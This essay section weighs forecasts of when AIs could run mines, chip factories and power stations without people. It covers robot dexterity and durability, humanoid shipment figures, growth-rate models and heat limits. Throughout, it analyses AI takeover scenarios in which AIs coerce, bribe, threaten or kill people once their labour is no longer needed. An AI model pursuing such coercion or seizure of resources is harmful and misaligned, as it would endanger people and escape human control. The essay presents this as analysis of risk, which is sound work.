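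Self-sufficient AI corresponds roughly to adequacy in AI production, which Cotra defines as everything needed to make and run AI, from power plants to chip factories. AIs at that stage could survive without people, but in the example they would produce only 1 tonne of copper a day. An AI that wanted copper would therefore have good reason to keep the miners until supremacy, though one that feared them might accept losing the extra copper. Killing people becomes safer for AIs at adequacy, but keeping them remains profitable until supremacy, which could come many years later.

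Cotra's dates for these stages are guesses. She thought that AI research might already have reached adequacy, and that if it had not, it would within a couple of years. Whether it has is hard to tell, because no company would hand its research over to AIs that could barely manage it. She expected parity in research a couple of years later, with the equivalent of millions of AI researchers at work instead of thousands of human ones, and supremacy within another year. In her view, the resulting AIs would learn practical skills such as mining and electrical engineering from far less data than AIs need today. Reaching the same stages in production would then mostly require installing AI in enough places and building enough robots for it to control.

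Those intervals add up to about five years. Cotra thought self-sufficient AI was possible within five years of January 2026 and more likely than not within ten. If AI research takes the first five years, her ten-year forecast leaves about five more to make mines, chip factories and power stations able to run without people.

### Why Lee expects it to take decades

Timothy B. Lee, who writes about AI and robotics for Understanding AI, gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. His median forecast is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never arrives at 10% or 20%. In their 2026 debate, Cotra and Lee agreed on many facts but disagreed about how long physical work would hold AIs back.

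Lee doubts that robots now on sale can handle objects nearly as well as people do. A human hand has many touch sensors and can make very precise movements. Robots can learn to dance fairly easily, but picking up a fragile object without crushing it requires exactly the right amount of force. According to Clara Collier, who chaired the debate, the roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks engineers don't yet have the sensors to record what a skilled hand feels, so they can't collect the data a robot might learn from. Collier also gave a common reply, that robots may not need to copy the hand. Self-driving cars make up for the weaknesses of cameras with radar and laser sensors, and a robot hand could similarly combine pressure sensors with infrared ones.

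Cotra thinks robots are held back more by poor brains than by poor bodies. If she is right, better AI could make existing robots much more useful without any change to their hands. Some evidence supports this. Denain and Rivière (2026) note in the Epoch AI report *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that the robotics company Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers. But they also note that Tesla's current humanoid robot has roughly 50 motorised parts in each hand, so at least one manufacturer considers dexterous hands worth a lot of effort.

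Durability may be harder to improve with software. Lee describes a prototype that costs perhaps a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repairs after a few days. A human body can work for decades, and a cut finger heals by itself. A robot whose elbow motor wore out every week would be useless to a business that had to send it back to the factory for repair.

The harm that frequent breakdowns would do to an AI economy depends on how much work each repair takes. Suppose that a robot works for seven days before it breaks, and that fixing it takes another robot one day. About a seventh of all robot labour then goes into repairs, a substantial but manageable share. If each repair takes seven days of robot labour, including the work of making the spare parts, the robots can do nothing but repair one another. If it takes eight, the number of working robots gradually falls.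 A fleet of unreliable robots could therefore sustain itself, but only if robots could make and fit the parts with little labour.

Lee's other worry is tacit knowledge, which is what workers know but nobody has written down. Suppose everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained. Lee thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know details such as which settings prevent a fault in a particular machine. Cotra replies that companies will train AIs on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that very capable AIs could rediscover the rest by reading the textbooks, doing the job badly at first and learning from their mistakes. Both replies are plausible for chip factories, where there is a lot of money to be made. Collier pointed out that AI production also depends on many obscure suppliers,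 whose work might not be worth automating. Cotra's answer is that general-purpose robots would learn many such jobs at once, much as language models learned coding and essay-writing at around the same time.

Lee's confidence comes largely from watching other robots. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small robots delivered lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere, perhaps because they need human maintenance and earn thin margins. Waymo's self-driving cars took far longer than expected to go from handling 99% of situations correctly to handling nearly all of them, and building enough of them to replace most taxis will take years more. Even with a humanoid prototype that could do everything a person can, Lee would expect another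 10 to 20 years before there were hundreds of millions of cheap, repairable robots.

These are good reasons to doubt that human companies would automate everything within ten years. They apply less well to AIs that already held most of the power. These AIs would not need a regulator's approval, and they could keep an unprofitable delivery robot running if they wanted independence from people badly enough. They would still have to deal with robots' worn-out motors and clumsy hands. Lee also concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if somebody redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs.

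Lee and Cotra largely agree on what would settle the argument. Both would watch the number of humanoid robots and how quickly their abilities improve, and Lee would pay special attention to their cost and ease of repair. He thinks humanoids are the best early sign because he expects specialised robots to keep needing humans to carry boxes to them or fix them. Cotra would count any automation that took over more of the work of producing AI.

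### What robots were doing in 2026

By these measures, robotics was growing quickly from a very low level. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, most of them for research or marketing. Counterpoint Research counted more than 38,000 shipped in the first nine months of 2026, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026), a Chinese news report.

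Nobody knows exactly how many humanoid robots were shipped in the first half of 2026. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports Counterpoint's figure of more than 22,000 worldwide, a rival firm's 19,100, and a Chinese industry alliance's claim of over 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports a still higher claim from another Chinese industry body. Industry bodies have an interest in high numbers, so the research firms' counts are probably more reliable. Even the highest count is tiny compared with the number of people who do physical work.

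Most of the growth in the third quarter came from robots that greet or guide the public in places like theme parks and shops. A Counterpoint analyst quoted by IT之家 says that robots in factories and warehouses are still at the proof-of-concept stage, and expects clearer growth there in the first half of 2027. Some reports are more enthusiastic about factory work. City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors* reports that the research firm IDC regards manufacturing as the main frontier for humanoids. The two assessments are compatible, because makers can concentrate on factory work before their robots are good at it.

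City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes a Chinese maker of wheel bearings that uses 15 humanoid robots to load parts into machines. Each loading takes a robot 35 to 40 seconds, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker and as little as 10 for a fixed robotic arm. In a year, the robots handled just over 60,000 parts. If each part needs one loading, a skilled worker could have done the same in about 250 hours, or a little over six weeks of full-time work. The robots succeed more than 98% of the time, but a 2% failure rate would still mean that somebody has to deal with a failure about every half-hour for each working robot.

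The bearing factory also offers some support for Cotra's view that brains matter more than bodies. When the robots arrived, they could not hold the parts steadily. Engineers fixed this with about 15,000 practice grasps and repeated adjustments to the software and grip force. But the parts have an inner diameter of 80 to 120 millimetres, which makes them easier to hold than a loose wire. City News Service says that nobody expects humanoids to do harder jobs in car production, such as wiring, welding and painting, for at least eight years. Cotra's ten-year forecast would fit that timeline only if nearly everything else went well.

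Ordinary industrial robots are far more numerous. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* puts the number in use in 2025 at 5 million, after factories installed more than 600,000 that year. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that China's electrical and electronics industry installed 96,400 of them. But most industrial robots repeat a few movements in one place and rely on people to supply and repair them. Under an ambitious plan for factory robots, Shanghai aims to have 600 for every 10,000 workers by 2028, which would still be about 17 workers per robot.

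City News Service reports that robotic arms already install memory cards in servers at a Shanghai factory, and that a humanoid robot has plugged optical parts into data-centre equipment in a demonstration. These are the last steps in making AI hardware, long after the chip is made. Lee believes that machines already do most of the routine work inside chip factories, and that people stay mainly to fix the machines. If so, the remaining jobs there are among the hardest to automate. Cotra thinks somebody should measure how automated the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC is, and which tasks humans still do at each step from power generation to finished chips.

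Making robots takes people too. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories able to produce 10 million humanoids a year would need between 40,000 and 120,000 workers, plus about 40,000 to build the factories. The estimate excludes the people who make the motors, gears and metal. Capable robots could eventually take over much of this work, but people would have to build the early ones.

### Clever minds in simple bodies

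Byrnes thinks a sufficiently clever AI could manage without people even if its robots were very poor. He imagines that everyone on Earth has died, leaving one AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. It runs on a single chip attached to a solar panel and controls two robots. It uses them to search neighbouring houses for more chips and panels, and each set it finds can run another copy of it. The robots repair each other and build more robots from scrap.

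Byrnes argues that the equipment AIs would rely on need not break down soon. Solar panels last about 30 years, and chips can last for decades with maintenance. Students have built fingerless robots for $20,000 that can vacuum a floor and cook a meal under remote control. The AIs would eventually have to make their own chips, which Byrnes thinks they could do with much simpler equipment than humans use. Electron-beam machines can draw very fine circuits and are far easier to build than the best lithography machines. They are too slow for companies to use for mass production, but AIs in no hurry could fill enormous warehouses with them.

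A critic replied that the power grid would collapse within days or weeks of humanity's death, and the AIs would then stop running. The critic conceded that Byrnes's AI could rebuild industry, though painfully and slowly, because Byrnes had assumed it would have its own solar panel. The critic's point still holds for AIs that can run only in large data centres. Byrnes's argument depends on future AI being efficient enough to run an outstanding mind on about one chip.

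If Byrnes is right, AIs could become self-sufficient in Cotra's sense long before robots had replaced the world's workers, because they could rely on decades' worth of leftover equipment while they learned. But this route would be unattractive to AIs that already ran most of the world economy, because they would be giving up data centres and trading partners for leftover equipment. The possibility matters most for an AI that has little to lose or expects humans to destroy it.

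AIs might also bypass robots. Cotra suggests that superintelligent AIs could direct people and robots in biology laboratories to create tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She imagines that AIs might eventually run inside machines similar to bacteria, which could replicate within hours using common elements such as carbon and oxygen. These machines would not need pure quartz or motors for robot elbows.

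Living cells show that small things can build copies of themselves from common materials, but not that anyone could design cells that run an AI, or how long learning to do so would take. Lee accepts that enough clever AIs would probably find a way, but he thinks it could take decades. He compares the problem to building an artificial bird. Engineers can make an aeroplane that outperforms birds in some respects, but they are nowhere near making one that lands on a branch and uses as little energy as a bird. Cotra finds it hard to justify a very low probability for the biological route, and much of her disagreement with Lee is about how quickly AIs far more intelligent than any human could invent new technology.

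### The last one per cent

Cotra guesses that today's AIs depend on the work of tens of millions of people, though she says she does not know the number. Suppose it is 40 million. If machines took over 99% of that work and output stayed the same, the AIs would need only 400,000 people, or about one in every 20,000 people alive today.

AIs would need more people if output grew. With machines doing 99% of the work, an AI industry 100 times as large as today's would again need 40 million people. Lee expects companies to do something like this for a long time, automating 95% to 99% of a job, hiring a person for the rest and expanding production. The number of people that AIs need can therefore stay high even as each chip or megawatt requires less human work.

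Lee also argues that the remaining work would be scattered. Somebody has to be at a particular mine in Chile when a machine jams, and somebody else has to climb a telephone pole or crawl under a building to connect a cable. Suppose the 40 million people work at 10,000 distant sites, with 4,000 at each. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes about five people per site, because a week has 168 hours and each person works 40.

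| Share of the work that machines take over | People needed if they can work anywhere | People needed if every site must have someone on duty |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| 99.9% | 40,000 | 50,000 |
| 99.99% | 4,000 | 50,000 |

Once machines do 99.9% of the work, further automation hardly reduces the number of people in the last column unless it lets some sites run with no people at all. Lee thinks that having workers spread across sites like this makes it implausible that a few thousand people could keep an AI civilisation going. Cotra thinks it is possible if there are also millions of robots.

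All these numbers are small compared with 8 billion. The AIs' dependence on humans would protect the transformer repairers, but not schoolteachers or anyone else whose work the AIs could do without. The repairers would need food and medical care, but machines might supply both. The AIs would have to let some people raise and teach children if they expected to need repairers for generations, but not if they expected to need them for only ten years.

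The repairers might use their position to protect others. If all 400,000 refused to work until the AIs guaranteed everyone's safety, the AIs' industry would slowly collapse. But the repairers would have to organise across thousands of sites, probably over communication networks that the AIs controlled. Any repairer could accept a private offer to keep working, and the AIs could also threaten repairers' families. Cotra warns that once AIs need only hundreds or thousands of people, a small number of coerced workers or willing defectors could be enough for the AIs to take over. Byrnes likewise expects an AI to get what it needs from people by hiring, bribing, persuading, threatening or tricking them.

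Competition between AIs would help the human repairers a little. If the power company's AI treated them badly, the bank's AI could offer them better conditions, provided that the AIs let people change employers. An AI that could seize another's workers would have less reason to treat workers well.

AIs could also start relying on human labor well before they had good robots. Cotra asked Lee about a society in which AIs make all the important decisions and humans do the manual work, wearing cameras and earpieces so that the AIs can tell them exactly what to do. Lee hoped that people would not put up with it, but he thought it could become possible a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost. The AIs would need people during that time, though perhaps tens of millions rather than billions. The cameras would also record how people did the jobs that robots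 still had to learn, which would help train robots to replace them.

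## How fast robots could multiply and what speed changes

AIs would need people for physical work until there were enough robots to do it. How long that took would depend at first on factories that people run, and later on how quickly robots could build more robots.

### The growth of machines that build machines

Suppose that robots, factories, mines and power stations can keep producing without any people, and call all this equipment capital. The AIs reinvest a share *s* of output, each unit of capital produces *a* units of output a year, and a fraction *d* of the capital wears out each year. The capital then grows at the rate

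*g* = *s* × *a* − *d*.

In an invented example, $100 billion of capital produces $100 billion of goods a year. If the AIs put 60% of those goods into new capital and a tenth of the old capital wears out each year, the growth rate *g* is 0.6 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.5 a year. With continuous compounding, the doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by *g*, or 0.69 / 0.5, which is about 1.4 years.

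How fast robots multiply depends on the AIs' goals as well as on engineering. A paperclip maximizer that turned 90% of its output into paperclips would reinvest only enough to replace worn-out machines, so its capital would not grow. Lee's fragile robots would also prevent growth if 60% of the capital wore out every year.

Going from 10,000 robots to a billion takes 16.6 doublings. That is nearly 17 years if the number doubles every year, or about 4 years if it doubles every quarter. Starting from 40,000 robots, roughly the number of humanoids that makers shipped in the first nine months of 2026, would save only two doublings.

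Robot counts are a rough measure of what an economy can make. *Toward deep automation* points out that a chain of 1,000 simple machines that each make one movement can do the work of 1,000 general-purpose robots. AIs could therefore automate a factory with far fewer humanoid robots than it once had workers.

### From human hands to robot factories

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, estimate doubling times for a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. They call the paper a rough research note and are not very confident in its methods. They expect this loop to start after AI has sped up its own development, because thinking is easier to automate than physical work. A company can also run millions of copies of a new AI at once, but it would need years to build millions of robots. AIs could therefore plan much better than people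 while still relying on them for physical work.

In the first of the three stages in Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion*, AIs direct human workers. They estimate that better instructions could double each worker's output, better-run firms could triple it, and moving office workers to manual jobs could double total output again, for a combined gain of about tenfold. One reader doubted the last doubling, because most of the world's workers already do manual work and many office workers might prefer unemployment. Without that doubling, the gain would be about sixfold.

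Robots replace the human workers in the second stage. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would initially double in about a year, although they give a looser estimate of a few years at the end of an appendix. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years when demand was high.

Davidson and Hadshar's preferred evidence is the ratio of factories' output to their value. In 2022, American manufacturing produced value equal to about half of its physical capital. At that rate, if all the output had been new capital, it would have matched the existing stock in about two years. They think clever AI managers could cut this time by a factor of two to four. But the comparison leaves out the mines and power stations that supply manufacturers, so it is weak evidence about a whole economy.

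The second estimate starts from wages. A humanoid that did a $40,000-a-year job around the clock, twice as well as an average worker, would earn $240,000 a year and pay back a $100,000 price in five months. The price assumes that factories to build the robot already exist. Allowing for new factories raises the estimate to between one and two years, and replacing expensive human engineers with AIs lowers it to about one year.

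Growth could also accelerate, because manufacturers usually learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. Davidson and Hadshar guess that the number of robots would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. If the first doubling took a year and the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, going from 10,000 robots to a billion would take just under six years, instead of nearly 17 at a constant rate. The last doublings would take about 11 days each, which is far too fast for any factory people know how to build.

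The third stage is nanotechnology, in which atom-scale machines build larger things. Davidson and Hadshar think doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, since fruit flies in ideal conditions can double in about a day and rats in about six weeks. The comparison is limited, because a fly cannot build a power station. Some readers found the estimate too slow. One suspected that a superintelligence could develop nanotechnology in a few days with one laboratory, which would make ordinary robots almost irrelevant. Epoch AI complains in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* that people rarely work out how hard such technologies would be to develop, so any date for this stage is close to a guess.

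### Mines, permits, construction and scarce parts

Including the suppliers makes the estimate for the second stage more reliable. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He assumes that robots and computers replace every worker but technology otherwise stays as it was in 2017, and finds that output could double roughly every year.

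His series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, explains how much various obstacles would slow this down. The table shows the growth rate if factories run day and night with pauses for maintenance. Each row adds an obstacle to those above it.

| What the calculation includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computers at a realistic cost | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
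| Mining and fossil fuels at twice the cost | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| Delays in delivery and construction | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| Some output consumed instead of reinvested | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

Binder argues that a greater need for mining equipment would slow growth only slightly, because mining is only about 1% of output. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* had objected that robots cannot make factories from nothing and that the price of energy and raw materials would soar. If copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed two or three times as much equipment, and other metal mines about one and a half times as much, growth would fall by only about 0.02 a year. Oil is a bigger problem, since building four times today's capital would largely exhaust it. An economy that ran on solar or nuclear power instead would double in about a year and a half.

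These figures cover the equipment a mine needs but not the time it takes to find ore and open a pit. Binder's model includes delays, but the last two rows of the table assume an average of only six months for buildings and other structures. If the average wait were two years, which corresponds to about four years of construction, the economy in his model would still double in about a year and a half, without any extra mining costs. Slow mines would therefore delay the explosion but not prevent it, unless every other industry had to wait for one particular metal.

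The existing economy could not grow at these rates immediately, because it makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that electricity and other utilities would take four to five years to double for the first time, and about half as long to double again. Robots would multiply faster at first, from almost none to more than 20 million in about four years. If they started at 10,000, their number would double every four or five months. Robots could not copy themselves that quickly, but ordinary factories would build most of them.

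**Permits.** Binder accepts that regulation would slow growth but expects some country to allow rapid growth, because that country would soon be much richer than its neighbours. If production doubles every year, a two-year head start means producing four times as much. This argument is strong where countries compete freely, but it assumes that a permissive country can get the chips and machinery it needs. In a world run by AIs, human permit rules would slow growth only as long as the AIs obeyed them.

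Several readers of Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* suspected that advanced chips would slow everything else, because they are very complicated to make and new capacity takes years to build. Binder answered that chips are a small share of the capital required and that higher spending could make up for long waits. He also conceded that one of his larger categories could contain a hidden bottleneck, which matters because robots cannot work without chips.

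A scarce human skill could slow growth in the same way. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could take it up, and production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. This assumes that a former accountant, for example, can learn to repair transformers and is willing to move for the work.

Other doubts are about the starting assumption more than the arithmetic. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a sceptic observes that earlier transformative technologies arrived without explosive growth. But steam engines and computers could not build and replace their own operators, so they are weak evidence about machines that could. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but show very little about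 how likely it is. The comment is fair, because Binder assumes full automation and does not try to predict when it will happen.

Another reader of Binder's series asked who would buy all these goods, since nobody needs a new car every other day. The reply was to imagine landing on an alien planet and building larger and larger automatic factories there. The native creatures' low demand for the products would not limit this growth, and if they held something the factories needed, the newcomers could pay, trick or kill them. The objection holds while humans decide what the economy makes, but human demand would not limit production among AIs that want things for themselves.

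### Critch's fictional factories

Growth is much faster in one of Critch's stories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more factories a day until it runs out of local resources. If none shut down, the number of factories would grow sixfold every day, so one factory would become more than a million in eight days. At that rate, going from 10,000 to a billion would take less than a week.

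Critch's factories are fictional, and he takes no position on how fast such a story could really happen. A factory that doubled in about nine hours would multiply faster than fruit flies while doing far more complicated work. Even the energy supply would grow too slowly to keep up with it. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder designs a very light solar power system that lasts only a year and needs technology not yet in use on a large scale. The system's panels, storage and the factories that make them could double in ten days to a month.

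Critch thinks self-copying factories may be more likely with many AIs than with one, because competition would favour whichever AIs produce fastest. A single AI in control could choose to grow slowly without rivals overtaking it.

### Land, heat and space

Physical limits would stop this growth on Earth, but people could lose the resources they depend on long before machines reached those limits. World energy use is about 20 terawatts, counting all fuels as well as electricity. Sunlight arrives at about 1,361 watts per square metre, and the Earth presents a disc of about 127 million square kilometres to the Sun, so it intercepts about 174,000 terawatts. Clouds, ice and land reflect about 30% of this, leaving about 120,000 terawatts for the Earth to absorb, or 6,000 times what humanity uses.

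| Energy use | Doublings from 20 terawatts | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 terawatts | 5.9 | Waste heat equals 1% of absorbed sunlight and warms the Earth by roughly 2 °C |
| 6,000 terawatts | 8.2 | Solar panels of Binder's design would cover all land |
| 12,000 terawatts | 9.2 | Waste heat warms the Earth by at least 6 °C |
| 120,000 terawatts | 12.6 | Waste heat equals all absorbed sunlight and warms the Earth by nearly 50 °C |

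Waste heat would start to matter after about six doublings, which would take six years at one a year or 18 months at one a quarter. The temperature estimates are rough, and they apply to energy that the Earth would not otherwise receive as heat, such as nuclear power. Solar panels add much less heat because they mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway. But they take up land, and people would run out of farmland long before panels covered all the land.

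The first billion robots would hardly affect any of this. At Binder's estimate of 1 kilowatt each, they would draw 1 terawatt, although the factories and mines around them would use more. Ten more doublings would bring the robots' own use to about 1,000 terawatts. So even if people and robots share the planet comfortably at first, that is poor evidence that they will continue to.

AIs might agree to limit heat, because hot air makes it harder to cool chips. But machines can work in places too hot for crops, so a limit that suited machines could be too high for people.

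Moving industry into space would give the AIs far more sunlight and take the waste heat off the Earth. Whether this would happen soon enough for people depends on how fast industry grows on Earth. Suppose AIs need ten years to build an industry in space that no longer relies on supplies from Earth. If energy use on Earth doubles every five years, it reaches 80 terawatts in that time, which people can probably live with. If it doubles every year, it reaches about 20,000 terawatts, and the move comes too late. Faster growth would also shorten the ten years, though perhaps not enough, because the AIs would first build the rockets and launch sites on Earth.

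A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* estimated that if all the AIs waited, they would lose access each year to about a ten-billionth of the resources they could eventually reach, because the universe is expanding. But a single AI that paused for a year while its rivals doubled would end the year half their size, so the faster AIs can grow, the more one of them would lose by sparing the Earth when its rivals do not.

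Once industry in space is much larger than industry on Earth, the AIs might leave the Earth alone if they have even a small reason to spare people, such as fear for their own property. If they have no such reason, expansion into space only delays the conflict, because they could return for the Earth's materials or block its sunlight with collectors in orbit.

### How long each side would need the other

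Speed matters most to Salib and Goldstein's case for trade. In their example, peaceful trade brings an AI more than a single attack only after 1,667 sales. Suppose an AI makes one sale a day to people and needs people until there are a billion robots. If the number of robots doubles every year, the AI could expect about 6,000 sales and would do better to trade. If it doubles every quarter, the AI could expect about 1,500 and would do better to attack at the start. The payoffs are invented, and an AI that foresaw the end of trade might attack sooner in either case, but faster growth reduces the trade an AI would give up by attacking.

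Humans would still depend on AIs after AIs had stopped needing humans. Once machines had run the farms and the water supply for a few years, most people would be unable to feed themselves without them. If robots multiplied quickly, this could happen before anyone had kept a reserve of human skill or equipment. Slower growth would give people time to keep a reserve, but over that longer period they could also forget how to use it.

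At first, a boom might raise people's wages. Binder expects investors to compete for machinery and construction workers, so more people might work in factories for a while. He also expects the prices of physical goods to rise in the short run. A builder could gain from this, but a retired schoolteacher's fixed income would buy less.

### Whether AIs would have a stake in the law

Assadi's argument depends on two things happening before AIs can do without people. The AIs must build up a lot of property under human law, and the human share of wealth must become small enough that robbing people is not worth the risk. The speed at which robots multiply affects these two conditions differently.

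In the earlier illustration, people were safe only if they owned less than about 1% of everything. Suppose people start with 99%, their wealth stays the same, and the AIs' wealth keeps doubling. The human share falls below 1% after a little over 13 doublings. That takes about 13 years if the AIs' wealth doubles every year and just over 3 if it doubles every quarter, so fast growth shortens the period in which people have a great deal worth stealing. The human share shrinks this way only if the AIs own the new robots, and it stays large if people own them.

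But AIs also have to expect one another to obey the law, and they learn to expect this through years of contracts, loans and court decisions that turn out as the parties expected. Three years might not be enough. An AI could have legal title to great wealth in a system that had never settled a serious dispute between AIs. The safest case for Assadi is that AIs acquire property quickly but depend on people for a long time, so that neither side can discard the courts.

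### Whether regulators could keep up

If a parliament takes three years to pass a law on self-replicating factories, the law will apply to a much larger industry than the one the parliament studied. The industry will be eight times as large if it doubles every year, and about 4,000 times as large if it doubles every quarter. In Critch's fast story, automated organisations make deals with mining and construction companies within six months, and then give people free houses and food. Officials who want to intervene in the first year face a public that is mostly delighted with what it is getting.

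Binder's slow first doubling is encouraging because, if electricity supply takes four to five years to double, governments would see the machines coming and could refuse sites, power connections or chips. But they would have to act while the boom was making their voters richer, and competition with other countries would tempt them not to. Binder calculates that if two equal economies could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything, but one reinvested only half, the other would be about twice as large after two years.

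Critch thinks competition can push people out at any speed, so speed mainly changes how long people have to protect the industries that serve them. Courts and regulators run by AIs could follow events much faster than human ones, though not necessarily for people's benefit.

### Who would be outbid

The schoolteacher could lose her land even if she isn't poor. Suppose she spends a tenth of her income on the land she needs for housing and food, and its price rises in step with the machine economy. If her income stays the same, the land will cost her entire income after 3.3 doublings. That would take about three years if the economy doubled every year, or ten months if it doubled every quarter. Slower growth would give her more time to move, buy a field or exchange a fixed pension for shares.

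Owning shares would protect people however fast robots multiplied, if the companies grew with the economy and kept paying their shareholders. If growth were slower, more people could buy shares before they became too expensive. But for someone with no land or shares and nothing to sell, slower growth would only delay the point at which a faster user of land and power outbids them.

### Why speed does not settle the question

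Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends least on speed, because an indifferent AI gains something by taking a garden whether its economy doubles in a month or a century. Suppose that AIs no longer need people and that their energy use grows by 2% a year. It would double about every 35 years, and the solar panels needed to power them, if built to Binder's design, would cover all land in about 285 years. People would lose a few fields at a time, and no single loss would seem catastrophic.

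Fast growth need not exclude people if it still depends on their work. In Binder's example, where people must do one task in 20, an economy that grew 20-fold in five years would need almost everyone for the remaining work. Employers would bid against one another for transformer repairers and train anybody willing to learn. Workers' wages would hold up until machines could do the remaining work too.
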